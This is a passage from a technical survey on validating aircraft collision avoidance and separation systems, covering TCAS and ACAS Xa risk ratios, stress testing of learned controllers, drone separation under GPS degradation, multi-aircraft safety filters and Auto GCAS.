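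*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) used a model built from nine months of US radar data, which covered 24 million flight hours and contained 393,077 encounters, or about one every 61 hours. Without TCAS, only about 0.3% of the modelled encounters ended in a near mid-air collision, so most randomly drawn encounters would have added little information. The study therefore used importance sampling, which draws dangerous encounters more often than they occur and reduces their weight to match. For example, if a type of encounter is sampled at ten times its actual rate, each one counts as a tenth of an encounter.

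The recordings also include manoeuvres that pilots made in response to TCAS. EUROCONTROL removed the effect of those manoeuvres where the radar had logged an advisory. Otherwise the model would have counted some of the avoidance that TCAS provided as part of how aircraft behave without it.

### The risk ratio

The main result of such a study is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = chance of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ chance without it

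A ratio of 5% means the system removes 95% of the risk. The remaining risk consists of unresolved near mid-air collisions, which happen with or without the system, and induced ones, which happen only with it.

In the US model, out of every 10,000 near mid-air collisions that would occur without TCAS, 128 remain unresolved when both aircraft have it and both pilots respond. TCAS induces another 31, so the risk ratio is 1.59%. If one pilot ignores the advisories, 534 remain unresolved and TCAS induces 427. Nearly half of the remaining risk then comes from TCAS itself, which can direct the pilot who follows its advisories into the other aircraft's path.

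Espindle and colleagues also give results from an older European model, for nearly the same software.

| Aircraft and pilots | US model | European model |
|---|---|---|
| Both have TCAS, both pilots respond | 1.59% | 2.0% |
| Both have TCAS, one pilot ignores it | 9.61% | 20.2% |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 12.29% | 22.1% |

Much of the difference comes from the traffic. In the US model, 60% to 75% of the aircraft fly level during the encounter, compared with 35% to 55% in the European one. TCAS predicts an aircraft's height less accurately when the aircraft is changing its climb or descent. A risk ratio therefore describes how a system performs in a particular kind of traffic.

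A low risk ratio does not always mean low risk, because risk also depends on how often encounters occur. The US model has about seven times as many encounters per flight hour as the European model. When one pilot ignores TCAS, the European risk ratio is twice as high as the US ratio, but the calculated rate of near mid-air collisions is about 4.9 per million flight hours in the United States and 1.3 in Europe.

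### Pilots who do not respond

The reduction in collision risk depends more on pilots' behaviour than on the choice of system. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, cites US radar data in which pilots near large airports followed 62% of initial "climb" and "descend" advisories. It also cites a survey of 3,800 pilots that suggests pilots ignore about 11% of advisories overall.

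Validation studies usually combine two simulated cases, one where both pilots respond and another where only one does. The Dutch study points out that this omits encounters where neither responds. A rough calculation with the US risk ratios shows how much this omission can matter, assuming that the two pilots decide independently and that TCAS has no effect if both ignore it.

| Chance that each pilot responds | Both respond | Only one responds | Neither responds | Overall risk ratio |
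|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 4.0% |
| 62% | 38% | 47% | 14% | 19.6% |

The last figure is probably too pessimistic, since the most common reason pilots gave for not following an advisory was that they could see the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. But EUROCONTROL estimates an even smaller benefit in service. It estimates that Europe would have a mid-air collision about every 3 years without TCAS and has one about every 10 years with it, which implies that roughly 30% of the risk remains. A drone that carries out its backstop's commands automatically would avoid the loss of protection caused by pilots, but not the loss caused by bad data or by other aircraft.

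### What the newer system gained

An early Flight Safety Foundation report quoted simulations in which ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners, was 10 to 20 times better than TCAS at avoiding near mid-air collisions. EUROCONTROL later simulated 9 million encounters and found a much smaller gain. With accurate surveillance data and pilots who responded to advisories, the risk ratio was 3.7% to 4.2% for ACAS Xa and about 4.9% for TCAS. ACAS Xa's advantage grew to about 47% when one pilot ignored the advisories.

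The clearer improvement was in nuisance alerts. In a validation study, the SESAR Joint Undertaking assumed that half of all resolution advisories in Europe are operationally undesired. Many occur when an aircraft is about to level off 1,000 feet from another, as its air traffic controller intended. ACAS Xa cut the total number of advisories by about 60%. This reduction also affects safety, because pilots who get many false alerts may start to ignore real ones.

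Among 86 very close encounters in the radar data, ACAS Xa gave no advisory to change the flight path in 13, compared with 2 for TCAS. This failed one of the European acceptance criteria, but the standards groups accepted it as part of a trade-off for fewer alerts overall and a lower collision risk. According to EUROCONTROL, these cases occurred only when the aircraft were converging very slowly, and they did not substantially raise the collision risk in its simulations. ACAS Xa also did worse than TCAS between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, although both systems left very little risk there. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa on balance, and EASA's *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024) proposed rules for its use.

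Validation teams usually simulate each encounter once with perfect altimeters, then adjust the final height difference for likely errors. The Dutch study shows that this method misses cases where a small error during the encounter changes the system's advice. In one simulated encounter with an unresponsive pilot, two runs that differed only in their sensor errors ended with the aircraft 1,380 feet and 53 feet apart in height.

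In encounters with turns but no change in climb or descent, the usual shortcut underestimated the chance of a near mid-air collision by 5.3% for TCAS and 38.8% for ACAS Xa. One possible reason for the larger error is that engineers tuned ACAS Xa using estimates made with the same shortcut, which fitted the system to the shortcut as well as to avoiding collisions. A controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator runs the same risk, because all of its training adapts it to that simulator.

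### What a clean record can show

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true chance of failure per trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, an engineer who sees no failures in 100 runs can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. A controller that failed 3% of the time would still have a 4.8% chance of passing all 100.

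A system must fly about 30 million hours without a failure to show a failure rate below one per ten million flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 drones, each flying eight hours a day, would need more than ten years to do this. One failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, and retraining the network would produce a new controller with no flight record.

The Dutch study shows how little a batch of simulations with no near mid-air collisions can establish. With perfect sensors, ACAS Xa had none in 50,000 encounters with turns, which puts the upper bound on the rate at 6 in 100,000. When the team added sensor errors and ran a million simulations, the rate was about 5 in 100,000, which the first batch would not have ruled out.

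Encounter models make up for limited flying time by leaving out the uneventful hours. At one encounter per 61 hours, 500,000 encounters sampled in their natural proportions represent about 31 million flight hours. But the results depend on how accurately the model describes those encounters, and running it longer cannot correct its errors. EUROCONTROL warns that millions of runs may keep recreating nearly the same situations, while a single kind of encounter missing from the model could account for most of the real risk. EUROCONTROL simulated no encounters with more than two aircraft because there were too few recordings to build a reliable model of them.

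The parts of a system can also have very different amounts of evidence behind them. EUROCONTROL tested the logic that chooses advisories on the equivalent of billions of flight hours, but the tracking software that feeds it had only tens of thousands of hours of data. By the rule of three, 30,000 hours without a failure would show only that failures are rarer than one in 10,000 hours. Two recent faults in TCAS surveillance software escaped careful testing and took more than a year to find and correct.

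### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing lets a search algorithm control part of a simulation and rewards it for making the system under test fail. In *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, Guo, Brittain and Wei, at George Washington University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, applied this method to a learned controller that adjusts the speeds of airliners.

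In each run, 30 simulated Airbus A320s entered a sector with two crossing routes, at intervals of 4 to 6 minutes. They could change speed every 12 seconds but could not leave their routes. Most followed the learned controller. One, two or five instead followed a hostile neural network, which earned more reward the closer its aircraft came to another, up to a maximum at 3 nautical miles. For comparison, the team also let these aircraft change speed at random. The table gives the average number of aircraft per run that lost separation, over 200 runs.

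| Uncooperative aircraft | Hostile network | Random speed changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 |

The search helped most when there were few hostile aircraft. With five, random behaviour did nearly as much damage as the behaviour the search found. Some of the failures were between two aircraft that both used the learned controller, so the effects of one aircraft's bad behaviour could spread through the traffic.

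Aircraft also lost separation in encounters that did not involve a hostile aircraft. In one test, ten aircraft could not receive information about the others and held their speed, alongside one hostile aircraft. An average of 8.09 aircraft per run lost separation, mostly in encounters between an aircraft holding its speed and one using the learned controller. In another test, every aircraft used the learned controller. When the search varied only the lowest speed allowed, it found a setting at which 1.60 aircraft per run lost separation. When it also varied the highest speed, that rose to 5.40, compared with 2.60 for settings chosen at random. The controller can only change speed, so a narrower range of speeds leaves it less room to manoeuvre.

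These numbers are not failure rates for real traffic, because Guo and colleagues chose how many aircraft would be hostile, and nothing made the hostile network favour likely behaviour. The result would be alarming if such an aircraft turned up on one flight in a thousand, but it might hardly matter at one in a billion. Importance sampling also focuses on dangerous cases, but unlike this search, it keeps the weights needed to work back to a rate.

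A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence, since it may have missed them. When Guo and colleagues had their search vary the lowest speed and the hostile aircraft together, it repeatedly got stuck on settings that were worse than nearby ones but not the worst overall. Designers of a fixed safety layer can still replay each failure the search does find and check whether the layer would have acted in time. Guo and colleagues tested the learned controller without such a layer.

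### Learning when to switch

Simulation can also be used to design the switch between a learned controller and its fallback. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) trained such a switch for a simulated six-rotor drone. The drone had to follow a planned path inside a box of permitted airspace, with no other aircraft present. Random winds were strong enough to push it out of the box on about a quarter of flights. The fallback cut the motors and opened a parachute, so the switch could act only once per flight.

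The hand-made rule opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a set distance of the edge. The learned switch also used the drone's velocity and the wind. In training, it lost 1 point if the drone left the box and a smaller amount, α, if it opened the parachute. If the parachute always worked, the best policy would be to open it whenever the chance of leaving the box exceeded α. With α at 0.1, one escape counts as much as ten parachute openings.

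At first, the learned switch opened the parachute on every flight, so its training included no completed flights. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting the training with flights controlled by the hand-made rule. Across the settings they tried, the trained switch kept the drone inside the box more often than the rule did for the same number of parachute openings.

A drone flying parallel to the edge, 5 metres inside it, may be in no danger, while one 20 metres inside and heading straight out in a strong tailwind may already be impossible to save. A rule based on distance alone misjudges both cases, which also makes it a weak baseline. TCAS has long used the time to closest approach instead of distance alone, and a fixed rule based on the time to reach the edge might have closed much of the gap without any learning.

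Any such switch has to balance missed dangers against needless interruptions. When danger is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most interruptions needless. If a drone needs its fallback on one flight in 10,000 and the switch raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, it would interrupt about 100 safe flights for every dangerous one.

A learned switch can reduce the interruptions, but it puts an unverified component back into the backstop, as the switching network that Miller and colleagues trained does. Aware of this, Lazarus and colleagues avoided neural networks. Their switch uses a weighted sum of nine measurements. The weights are learned, but an engineer can read them all and work out the decision for any situation, which makes the switch easier to check. They did not prove that it always acts in time, and they left analysis of the whole system in motion to future work.

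The gain is also harder to get when the fixed rule is good. A Simplex monitor that uses the exact safe set already waits until the last moment at which the fallback is guaranteed to work. A learned switch could interrupt fewer flights only by waiting longer, which would void the guarantee. Learning therefore helps most where the fixed rule is crude, but in those cases engineers could improve the rule instead.

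### Traffic that the controller changes

Simulated encounters are good evidence for judging a new version of TCAS. The new version does the same job as the old one in much the same traffic, so the radar recordings remain relevant, and engineers can compare the two versions on identical encounters. The method has also found real faults. In 2000, European modelling showed that TCAS sometimes failed to reverse a bad advisory, and monitoring of real flights later confirmed this.

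A learned controller in the separation provision layer would weaken this evidence, because it would help produce the encounters. In both the US and the recent European models, an air traffic controller was handling at least one of the two aircraft, so the models reflect which mistakes people make and which they avoid. EUROCONTROL could remove the effect of TCAS from its recordings, but nobody can replace the human controller in them with a neural network that has never handled that traffic. For new types of aircraft, Katz and colleagues warn that there may not be enough data to build an accurate model.

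The US results allow a rough estimate of the effect. When only one aircraft had TCAS, an older version of the system had a risk ratio of 10.8% if the other aircraft flew level and 16.1% if it did not. The other aircraft flew level in about 70% of cases, which gives an overall ratio of roughly 12.4%. If a learned controller resolved conflicts by changing height so often that only 30% of cases were level, the ratio would rise to about 14.5% with no change to TCAS. If the controller also created twice as many dangerous encounters, there would be about 2.3 times as many near mid-air collisions.

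Engineers could instead run the learned controller in simulated traffic, collect the encounters it creates, and test the backstop on those. They would have to repeat this after each retraining, and the backstop's interventions would also change the traffic. When many drones fly close together, one drone's avoidance manoeuvre can cause a conflict for another, so testing aircraft only in pairs would miss part of the risk.

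## Simulated urban traffic: learned separation with and without a safety filter

Many learned controllers would act at once over a city, and each would change the traffic the others have to deal with. Nearly all the evidence about how well this would work comes from simulation.

Drones in city traffic have little time to avoid each other. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) simulates delivery drones that detect each other within 500 metres. Two drones approaching head-on, each at a cruising speed of 20 metres a second, would reach the 100-metre separation minimum 10 seconds after detection. At their top speed of 36 metres a second, they would reach it in less than 6 seconds.

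Position data are also worse. Buildings block and reflect satellite signals, which can put a drone's calculated position out by 10 to 60 metres, according to measurements that Zongo and colleagues cite. An error of 60 metres hardly matters to airliners that keep 5 nautical miles apart, but it is more than half of a 100-metre minimum. Attackers can also broadcast false signals (spoofing). Air traffic controllers can check an airliner's position by radar, but the positions that small drones broadcast usually go unchecked.

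The drones would also not each have a human controller, since operators want a few remote pilots to supervise many flights. The drones may belong to competing companies, whose controllers pursue different goals and do not share their plans. *Learning-based decision making for safe and scalable autonomous separation assurance* (Brittain, 2021) proposes training a network to infer other aircraft's intentions from their movements.

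### Why safe pairs do not make safe traffic

Zongo and Wei's simulation compares two kinds of safety filter, with about 65 drones in each episode. Sixty-five drones form 2,080 pairs, though many of those pairs never come near each other. Proving that a safety layer can handle any pair would not show that it can also handle three drones at once, and there are 43,680 possible groups of three.

The two drones from the geometry example show why. The second drone is 800 metres ahead and 30 metres to the left, and the first can avoid it by moving right at 10 metres a second if it starts within 12.7 seconds. We can add a third drone 900 metres ahead and 30 metres to the right, flying in the same direction and at the same speed as the second. If this were the only other drone, the first could wait up to 15.2 seconds before moving left. With both approaching, the first cannot go right for one and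 left for the other, because they arrive only 2.5 seconds apart. It has to pass both on the same side, and must start moving right within 9.2 seconds.

Between 9.2 and 12.7 seconds, a monitor that checks one pair at a time would therefore find a safe sidestep for each neighbour, although no sidestep avoids both. Control engineers call such a region a "leaky corner". *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated one with three simulated air taxis. Every pair started inside its own safe set and all three aircraft tried to avoid a collision, but they still came closer than the minimum separation. The full safety calculation grows too fast to repeat for every possible larger group, and finding leaky corners without repeating it remains an open problem.

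A manoeuvre that resolves one conflict can cause another. The 2010 study *Stability of Spatially Distributed, Intersecting Aircraft Flows Under Sequential Conflict Resolution Schemes* calls this the domino effect. Drones enter the simulated delivery routes at least 30 seconds apart, or 600 metres at cruising speed. If one slows to the minimum speed of 7.5 metres a second to let another cross, a drone following 600 metres behind will be within 100 metres of it after 40 seconds unless it slows down too.

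Ribeiro (2023) explains in *Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning* why fixed geometric rules work very well for two aircraft but less well in dense traffic. Two aircraft can follow the same rule and end up with compatible manoeuvres. In dense traffic, each aircraft keeps changing course to avoid the others, so its neighbours' predictions of its path go out of date and their manoeuvres become less effective.

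*Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) describes simulated encounters in which a chain of avoidance manoeuvres brought all the aircraft back to where they had started, so the cycle could repeat forever. This happened only when the aircraft resolved conflicts without explicit coordination.

### How the drones learn to give way

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, many drones learn in the same simulated airspace. In the simulator that Zongo and colleagues used, all the drones run copies of a single network. Each copy acts on what its own drone can detect, including at most five neighbours, but the training program updates the shared weights using the experience of all the drones.

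Every second, a drone receives a penalty for each neighbour within 500 metres. The penalty starts at zero and grows to 0.08 points as the distance falls to 100 metres, where it jumps to 1.08. Changing speed also carries a small penalty. One second just inside 100 metres therefore adds the same penalty as 13.5 seconds just outside it. Because both penalties count towards the same total, training may produce a network that changes speed less often at a small risk of a close pass.

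It is hard to work out which drone deserves the penalty. If two drones pass 90 metres apart, both lose points, even if one did everything it could and the other did nothing. Each drone also has to learn while the others' behaviour is changing. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much that behaviour shifts by discouraging large changes to the network in a single update.

Sharing a network makes it easier for the drones to coordinate, because each one learns to deal with copies of itself. Drones in a city with several operators would not have that advantage. Two companies' networks might each work well alone but learn opposite conventions for which drone goes first at a crossing.

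*Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* tests how well a learned controller handles route layouts that were not in its training. The controller's network encodes each neighbouring aircraft's distance, direction and relative speed as a list of numbers, much as a language model encodes a word. It then weighs these lists against each other to choose a speed change. The network can take in any number of neighbours, whereas older designs had a fixed number of slots.

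Aziz and Wei trained the network on about 75 days of simulated traffic on two crossing routes, then ran 1,000 evaluation episodes. A near mid-air collision meant two aircraft passing within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other, and the separation minimum was 5 nautical miles. The table gives averages per episode for the best version, with time in loss of separation summed over all pairs of aircraft.

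| Route layout | Aircraft | Near mid-air collisions | Time in loss of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crossing routes, as in training | 1 to 20 | 0.005 | 1,016 seconds |
| Three routes that merge | 1 to 20 | 0.001 | 30 seconds |
| Three routes that merge, then a crossing | 1 to 20 | 0.000 | 97 seconds |
| Random routes | 1 to 10 | 0.003 | 1,569 seconds |

The number of near mid-air collisions stayed close to zero on every layout. But on random routes, which stand in for unstructured airspace, aircraft spent far more time too close together, even though there were at most half as many of them. Changing speed helps less when aircraft meet at many different angles. The aircraft on random routes also had different target speeds, between 60 and 120 knots, while all those on the merging routes had a target of 110, so the lack of structure may not explain the whole difference.

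The random-route results also overstate real-world performance. Some of those layouts could work only if every aircraft hovered, so Aziz and Wei let the simulator remove an aircraft that had lost separation and was able to stop. A real air taxi would keep hovering, using up its battery and blocking the route. The simulation also assumed perfect position data and communications.

Giving the controller more ways to manoeuvre might help. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that can combine changes of heading, speed and flight level in 27 ways. In the densest simulated traffic, which was en route rather than urban, it succeeded in 94.1% of cases and had about 59% fewer near mid-air collisions than the next-best learned method. A safety layer would still have many failures to handle, because the controller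 failed in 5.9% of cases.

Learning may not be the best way to choose avoidance manoeuvres. In 2023, Ribeiro found that reinforcement learning could not yet outperform fixed geometric methods at resolving conflicts. It did help with surrounding decisions, such as setting speed limits, timing moves between layers of traffic, and choosing which headings to allow in each layer. Aziz and Wei compared their network only with other networks, so their study does not show that learning has since caught up with geometric methods. An operator could let a learned system organise the traffic and leave the avoidance manoeuvres to fixed rules.

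### Filtering the action or the observation

Zongo and Wei took a network trained on accurate data, froze it, and tested two ways of protecting it when position data were bad. The drones flew along crossing and merging routes about 10 kilometres long. The researchers ran each setting for 100 episodes.

A hypothetical adversary altered the reported positions and speeds, but not the headings, to make neighbouring aircraft look farther away and less likely to converge. At full strength, it could shift each position by 60 metres along each horizontal axis and each speed by 2 metres a second. At a degradation level of 0.5, the reported values were halfway between the true values and the adversary's.

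Both filters begin by working out the most dangerous traffic that fits the reports. The designer has to assume how bad the data might be. With an assumed level of 0.7, each drone's position could be off by 42 metres along an axis, so two drones could be 84 metres closer than they appear. The filters use this worst case differently:

- The action filter predicts the safety margin one second ahead for each of the three speed commands. If the network's choice fails the barrier-function condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that passes.
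- The observation filter gives the worst-case positions and speeds to the network as if they were real, and carries out whatever the network chooses.

The action filter made no measurable difference to safety, whatever level of error it assumed, even though at the most cautious setting it overrode almost every decision when the data were good. The observation filter did much better. The table shows the average number of passes within 100 metres per episode, with the filter assuming an error level of 0.7.

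| Actual degradation | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate data) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

Zongo and Wei attribute the gap to the different time horizons of the network and the action filter. The network has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over many seconds, and the action filter interrupts them based on a prediction for the next second. The observation filter leaves the sequences intact and starts them earlier.

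A simple crossing shows how the action filter can do this. Suppose two drones are each 260 metres from a right-angled crossing, approaching at 20 metres a second with accurate data. The network may have learned that one should speed up and the other slow down. But each filter's calculation treats the other drone's speed as constant, so under the filter's formula and main settings, slowing down is the only command allowed for either drone. Both slow down and still arrive together. If this continues, they eventually have no permitted command left, because they cannot fly slower than 7.5 metres a second.

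This is a weak test of a fixed safety layer. The filter could not command turns or climbs, looked only one second ahead and, unlike TCAS, could not coordinate with the other aircraft. The result is good evidence against attaching a crude one-step rule to a controller that never trained with it, but a full conflict detection and resolution layer might do far better.

The observation filter's success is not evidence for a fixed backstop either, because the network still makes every decision. If the network responds badly to the altered observations, no later step corrects the mistake. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that only action filtering offers a guarantee that does not depend on the network, and that a regulator who requires formal proof might prefer it despite its poor results. But that guarantee fails when no safe command is left, as can happen at the crossing.

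### When caution causes close passes

With accurate data, the observation filter raised the number of close passes from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode (from 2 to 8 over 100 episodes). If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 11% of the time. But the filter also made results worse with accurate data when it assumed the largest errors, so chance is probably not the whole explanation.

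This matters because the average in the table gives every level of degradation the same weight, and a real city might have good satellite reception most of the time. Suppose the data are accurate in 90% of episodes and degraded to level 0.5 in the rest:

without the filter: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.049 close passes per episode

with the filter: 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.073

The filter would then increase close passes by about half. On these figures, it reduces them only if the data are degraded in more than one episode in six. An operator could turn the filter on only when reception is poor, but a receiver may not notice a skilful spoofing attack.

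Zongo and Wei attribute the harm to excessive caution. Another possible cause is their published formula, which always moves two drones towards each other by the full 84 metres along each axis, even when they are already closer than that. A neighbour 10 metres to the left would then appear 74 metres to the right, and so farther away. A simple correction would be to stop the shift when the separation along that axis reaches zero.

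All these figures count passes within 100 metres, and possibly very few of these were near-collisions. The samples are also small. A rate of 0.01 is one event in 100 episodes, and even no events in 100 episodes would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 0.03. The improvement under degraded data is much too large to be due to chance, but the study cannot show that close passes are as rare as a regulator would require.

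The filter has other drawbacks. The average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 metres, so the drones kept more room than they needed. Zongo and Wei expect this to lengthen flights and reduce the number of drones a route can carry, but they did not measure either effect. The filter also loses most of its benefit if the designer assumes too little error. An attacker who could also falsify headings might defeat it by making a head-on encounter look like a crossing.

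### Training for bad data

An alternative is to train the network on corrupted data from the start. Zongo and colleagues first trained a network on accurate data and froze it. This network also estimates how well each traffic situation is likely to turn out, and they used its estimates to calculate which way to shift each reported position, speed and heading to make the situation look worst. They then trained a second network on reports that were sometimes accurate and sometimes shifted in this way.

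They added two further penalties. The first discouraged the new network from acting differently on accurate and corrupted reports, but a network can satisfy it by acting the same way whatever the reports contain. The second kept the new network close to the original when the reports were accurate. Without the second penalty, training went wrong, and the drones had many close passes even with perfect data.

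With accurate data, the original network and the robustly trained one were about equally safe. Passes within 100 metres stayed near zero until about 25% of the reports were corrupt for the original network, and about 35% for the robust one. With 95% corrupt, the original had about 18 such passes per episode and the robust one about 5.

The original network had at most 0.67 close passes per episode in the filter study, which used a similar airspace and the same training method. The difference probably comes from the attack. Here the reports switch at random between the truth and a false version, which can include the wrong heading, whereas in the filter study they are off by a steady fraction. These results therefore cannot show whether filtering or robust training works better. Zongo and Wei suspect the two would complement each other but have not tested them together.

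Zongo and colleagues also prove that the expected loss of reward is at most proportional to the share of corrupt reports, but this bound can be too loose to help. If 35% of reports are corrupt, and the network's choices under accurate and corrupt reports differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01, the bound is 4.9 times the largest value that any situation can have. The loss could never exceed about twice that value anyway. The bound also applies to average reward, which can be good despite a few close passes.

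The simulated corruption occurs independently each second. A real spoofer can first match the true signal and then move the reported position away slowly enough that the motion still looks natural. Zongo and colleagues did not simulate this, and they expect their network's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. A slow drift could also defeat a fixed layer that uses the same position data.

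### Safety layers for more than two aircraft

Choi and colleagues combined learning with a stronger action filter than the one-step speed rule. Their filter can turn an aircraft as well as change its speed, and it uses a safe set that a computer worked out in advance for every possible encounter between two aircraft. Each aircraft goes through three stages:

1. The learned controller chooses a command. Its training penalises it for having more than one aircraft approaching at close range.
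2. The system picks the neighbour with which the safety margin is smallest.
3. The filter adjusts the command to stay safe from that neighbour. It assumes that the other aircraft runs the same calculation and does its share.

The learned part therefore has to keep the traffic simple enough for the fixed part to work. Choi and colleagues prove that an aircraft can stay safe from all its neighbours if every pair is in its safe set and at most one neighbour is close enough to be a threat whatever the aircraft does. For air taxis with a minimum separation of 2,200 feet, the threshold for "close enough" was 4,600 feet.

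The filter was off for the first half of training, and then the required separation increased gradually. A filter that is strict from the start can keep the network from exploring, so it learns overly cautious behavior.

The method had no loss of separation in simulation with either four or eight small drones. With eight, two competing methods had drones too close together in about 9% of the recorded data. Air taxis were harder to protect because they cannot stop and need room to turn. Choi and colleagues simulated them on routes around San Francisco Bay with a minimum separation of 1,500 feet, and ran 25 episodes of each scenario.

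| Scenario and training | Share of data with aircraft too close | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Merging, 8 aircraft: no safety training | 0.055% | 676 seconds |
| Merging: trained with the filter | 0.042% | 618 seconds |
| Merging: filter and penalty for crowding | 0.021% | 451 seconds |
| Crossing, 16 aircraft: no safety training | 0.058% | 987 seconds |
| Crossing: trained with the filter | 0.129% | 781 seconds |
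| Crossing: filter and penalty for crowding | 0.056% | 661 seconds |

The full method made journeys much shorter in both scenarios, but at the crossing it was hardly safer than no safety training. At the crossing, training with the filter alone more than doubled the time aircraft spent too close together. The proof is written from one aircraft's point of view, so it does not rule out that the manoeuvres of that aircraft's neighbours will interfere with each other. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee when several aircraft meet at once.

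A shared plan can provide a stronger guarantee. In *Multi-Agent gatekeeper*, Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) simulated a group of aircraft following a leader through a three-dimensional city. The leader flies a path that a planner has already checked, and every follower can fall back on that path if its own plan becomes unsafe. A proof provides the guarantee, and the group also had no collisions in 100 randomised trials. But the method needs a leader whose path everyone accepts as the backup, so it suits one company's formation better than rival fleets crossing the same district.

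### Who should keep the drones apart

A central planner considers all the aircraft together, so it can find the joint solution that pairwise checks miss. In the 2021 simulation where endless cycles occurred, planning all the traffic in advance was the most efficient method, and uncoordinated avoidance in flight was the least. Ribeiro also concedes that three or more aircraft acting separately cannot guarantee the best overall solution.

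SkyGrid's *Enabling Scalable Urban Air Mobility Through Automated Flight Rules White Paper* (2026) proposes that an automated traffic management system become the "primary separator" for air taxis, with all communication digital. The company expects this may require a new class of airspace. SkyGrid has a commercial interest in the proposal, but the arrangement would at least make clear who must act when two operators' aircraft are in conflict.

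The main argument for self-separation is that a central system may not keep up. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM via A Unified Reinforcement Learning* (Murthy, Gao and colleagues, 2025) notes that central methods can find the best overall solution but take too long for large fleets, and that one failure can affect every aircraft. An aircraft that decides for itself has much less to calculate. *Game-theoretical approach to decentralized multi-drone conflict resolution and emergent traffic flow operations* (2023) argues that planning every drone's path centrally is neither feasible nor practical. NASA's presentation *Autonomous Flight Rules (AFR)* reports that self-separation scales well to dense traffic without organised flows. Its findings cover aircraft with pilots on board, so they support the principle more than its use by unsupervised drones.

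Planning and self-separation can be combined because they can work at different times. In the United States, traffic management for small drones so far covers only the planning stage. Operators share the volumes of airspace they intend to use and settle any overlaps, often before take-off. NASA's Digital Flight concept would add automated separation during flight.

Under Digital Flight, an operator's automated system would keep its aircraft separated from other traffic, and the operator would be accountable to the regulator for that separation. Wing and colleagues rule out relying on a pilot or air traffic controller as a backup, because that would limit traffic to what people can supervise. Aircraft would share their intended paths as well as their positions, so nearby aircraft would receive notice of a planned turn before it began.

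In July 2025, Wing and colleagues described a concept in which each operator would have to show how well its whole system performs, including sensors, communications and navigation, and would receive a separation minimum to match. If a drone approved for 100 metres met one approved for 300, the two would have to stay 300 metres apart. This would give companies a reason to improve their systems and let less capable systems operate with more room. A separate system could monitor for falling performance. The concept does not yet include figures for the required performance.

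The concept does not say whether the automation should be learned or fixed, but it makes the operator responsible for the outcome either way, so a company could not blame its network's training for a loss of separation. Responsibility is harder to assign when two automated systems cause a conflict together. *A 3D Game Theoretical Framework for the Evaluation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) simulated crowded airspace with both piloted and unmanned aircraft, and found the fewest separation violations when both kinds had to manoeuvre. Sharing the task of avoiding conflicts may therefore be safest, provided the manoeuvres are compatible.

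Setting a minimum separation for each pair of aircraft also leaves the three-aircraft problem unsolved. A NASA briefing on Digital Flight lists operators' ability to regulate traffic density among themselves as a separate capability. The condition derived by Choi and colleagues suggests that such regulation should let no more than one neighbour at a time come within the range where resolving one conflict can interfere with resolving another. Planners could enforce this by delaying departures or spacing out routes. A fixed layer proved safe for two aircraft would then mostly handle the two-aircraft encounters it was designed for, but the city would have to accept fewer flights.

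## Flight tests and automatic recovery systems in service

Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a fixed safety layer that can take the controls from the pilot. It prevents crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, often after becoming disoriented or losing consciousness in a hard turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

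TCAS issues instructions for the pilot to carry out, whereas Auto GCAS flies the avoidance maneuver itself. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) classes Auto GCAS as runtime assurance. The pilot fills the role of the untrusted controller, and neither the monitor nor the fallback uses machine learning.

### Why it waits until the last moment

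Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from navigation data and its known performance, then compares the path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path leads into the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It does this at the last instant, according to the manufacturer's account, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

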